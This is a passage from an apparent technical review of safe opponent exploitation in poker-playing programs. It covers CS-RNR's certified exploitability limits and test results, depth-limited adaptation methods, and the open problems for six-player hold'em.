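First, the program sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 groups by hand strength and whether the opponent faces a raise. When the opponent's cards aren't revealed, it divides the observation among the hands the opponent could hold. It tracks 30 action frequencies and calculates a confidence interval for each. The intervals are wide enough that, against an opponent whose strategy doesn't change, the chance of any false alarm during the match is at most about 5%, however often the program checks them.

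The program treats a frequency as a weakness only when its whole interval is more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. It then builds a cautious model using the end of the interval nearest to equilibrium. Suppose an equilibrium player would call 30% of the time, and the interval for this opponent runs from 50% to 70%. The model assumes that the opponent calls 50% of the time, which is 20 points too often. Where the program finds no weakness, the model assumes equilibrium play.

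The program then computes a response $x$ to this model, using a form of the data-biased response with one of seven confidence levels from 0 to 0.9. Before playing $x$, it calculates the response's exact exploitability in the original game, $B(x)$, which Li and Huang call its certificate. It plays $x$ only if $B(x)$ is within the limit, which was 0.15 chips a hand in the main test. At six points in an 800-hand match, it checks the strategy again with an updated model, and can raise its confidence by up to two levels or lower it as far as necessary.

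The calculation of $B(x)$ doesn't use the opponent model, so a bad model can make the program miss a profit or choose an unprofitable response, but can't make it exceed the limit.

Li and Huang compared CS-RNR with other methods against 24 opponents. Half made one or two glaring mistakes, and the other half departed slightly from equilibrium throughout the game. The table gives the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of the match.

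| Method | Gain, chips per hand | Highest exploitability of any strategy used |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | Not limited |
| Best response to the model in half of hands | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, confidence fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The all-or-nothing rule tests a suspected weakness in a tenth of hands and switches to a full best response only after the tests prove profitable. CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much as this rule. Against three opponents, the all-or-nothing rule lost money overall because it kept losing money on tests that never led to a decision.

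CS-RNR still gained only 18% of what a best response would have. It also did little better than the restricted response with fixed confidence, which happened to stay within the limit. Unlike CS-RNR, though, the fixed method has no mechanism to keep it there. When the researchers fixed confidence at 0.7 in a smaller test, exploitability reached 0.248.

When the model of the opponent is accurate, a restricted response can gain a lot while adding little exploitability. With perfect knowledge of one opponent who called far too often, a response at $p = 0.5$ achieved 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. Against an opponent close to equilibrium, almost no gain was available within the limit.

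Li and Huang also ran CS-RNR against opponents designed to attack it. One calculated a best response to each new strategy. Another made obvious mistakes until the program began to exploit them, then switched to a best response. In 36,000 hands of Leduc, a larger version of Leduc, and the bluffing game Liar's Dice, the expected loss never exceeded the certificate by more than the allowed rounding error of 0.005. In Leduc, the opponent that set this trap won 0.009 chips a hand from CS-RNR and 1.25 from the same program without a limit on losses. The guarantee follows from the mathematics, since no opponent can win more than a best response, so the absence of violations shows that the software worked as intended.

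CS-RNR's main weakness is that it is slow to confirm anything about an opponent. It needs about 1,000 observations to establish that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time rather than 10%, while a single test at two standard errors would need only about 25. It needs more because it monitors 30 frequencies continuously and ignores differences of less than ten points. An 800-hand match provides only 40 to 155 observations per group.

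Among the twelve opponents with small, widespread errors, a version of the program suited to longer matches began exploiting one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In the larger version of Leduc, three opponents with glaring mistakes would each have lost at least 1.3 chips a hand to a best response, but CS-RNR gained nothing from them in 800 hands because their mistakes came up too rarely.

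### Mistakes that come after the search stops

A program that searches only part of the way through a game can miss mistakes its opponent makes later. Earlier methods for adapting during search used a model of the opponent up to the depth limit and assumed perfect play after it. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) illustrates the problem with a game of Battleships where each player hides a one-square ship on a two-by-two board. The opponent always shoots at the top left square last, so a player who hides the ship there always wins. A program that looks only one or two moves ahead misses this because it assumes the opponent will shoot sensibly after that.

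Their remedy builds on continuation strategies like those in Pluribus. It solves two linked copies of the game, as in a restricted Nash response. The opponent can choose freely among the continuation strategies in one copy, but has to follow the model to the end in the other. The program must use the same strategy in both copies, so it looks for one that does well in both.

The new method found the winning square even when it looked only one move ahead. Milec and colleagues then tested it in Leduc hold'em. One opponent only checked or folded in the first round and only bet or called in the second. The earlier method won an average of 1 per hand from this opponent, and the new one won 2.3. Against a variant that folded to bets in the second round, the earlier method won 1 and the new one won 4.2. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, the new method won only slightly more than the earlier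 one, 2.54 compared with 2.48.

Those Leduc results used $p = 1$, a perfect model and no protection against other opponents. When the researchers added protection, the program could not find an unexploitable strategy because it had only two continuation strategies. The method provably matches a restricted Nash response if the players can choose among every strategy that isn't clearly inferior, but a larger game has far too many such strategies. In five-by-five Battleships, looking one move ahead would require about $10^{25}$ of them.

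### Which of the 2019 objections remain

Brown and Sandholm's first reason for using a fixed strategy was that exploiting someone makes a player exploitable. In small two-player games, the gift rule removes the expected loss from being exploited, and CS-RNR keeps it within a chosen limit even if the opponent knows the program's current strategy. Under CS-RNR, an opponent who finds the best reply can still win up to that limit on every hand. At 0.15 chips a hand, the program could lose 120 chips over an 800-hand match.

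The second reason, that learning takes too many hands, still holds. CS-RNR needed thousands of hands to confirm small errors in a game with 288 distinct situations. Guo's work shows that some errors can't be detected from any number of ordinary hands. Prepared responses and knowledge of a population can speed up learning, but they work best when opponents resemble players the program has already seen. Professionals who make few mistakes and change their play are the hardest opponents for all these methods to exploit.

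### What six-player hold'em would require

Safe exploitation in six-player poker would first need a different definition of safety, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees no particular result against five opponents, who could work together. Jeary and Turrini suggest that in multiplayer games too, the minimum acceptable result should be the worst-case result of the player's starting strategy. Any player can limit their average loss to 250 mbb/game by folding every hand, so a useful minimum would have to allow a much smaller loss. Brown and Sandholm published no worst-case figure for Pluribus.

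*Safe Equilibrium* proposes extending restricted responses to several opponents. It assumes that each opponent $i$ follows a separate model with probability $\epsilon_i$ and otherwise plays a best response. A program could then trust its model of a familiar opponent more than its model of a newcomer. But it would need enough data on each of five people, and most of them fold too early in a hand to show how they play later.

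The gift rule would also need changes. At a six-player table, Bob's mistake may benefit Carol and cost Ann money, so Ann can't add its full value to her account. She would have to calculate how much of that value she would get if everyone else played in the way that is worst for her.

Finally, the program would have to check each response before using it. CS-RNR's check takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc. No-limit hold'em is far too large for an exact check, even with two players. Li and Huang call a sound approximate check a central goal for future work. Local best response and trained adversaries can't serve as this check, because they give only a lower bound on exploitability, and enforcing a limit on losses requires an upper bound.
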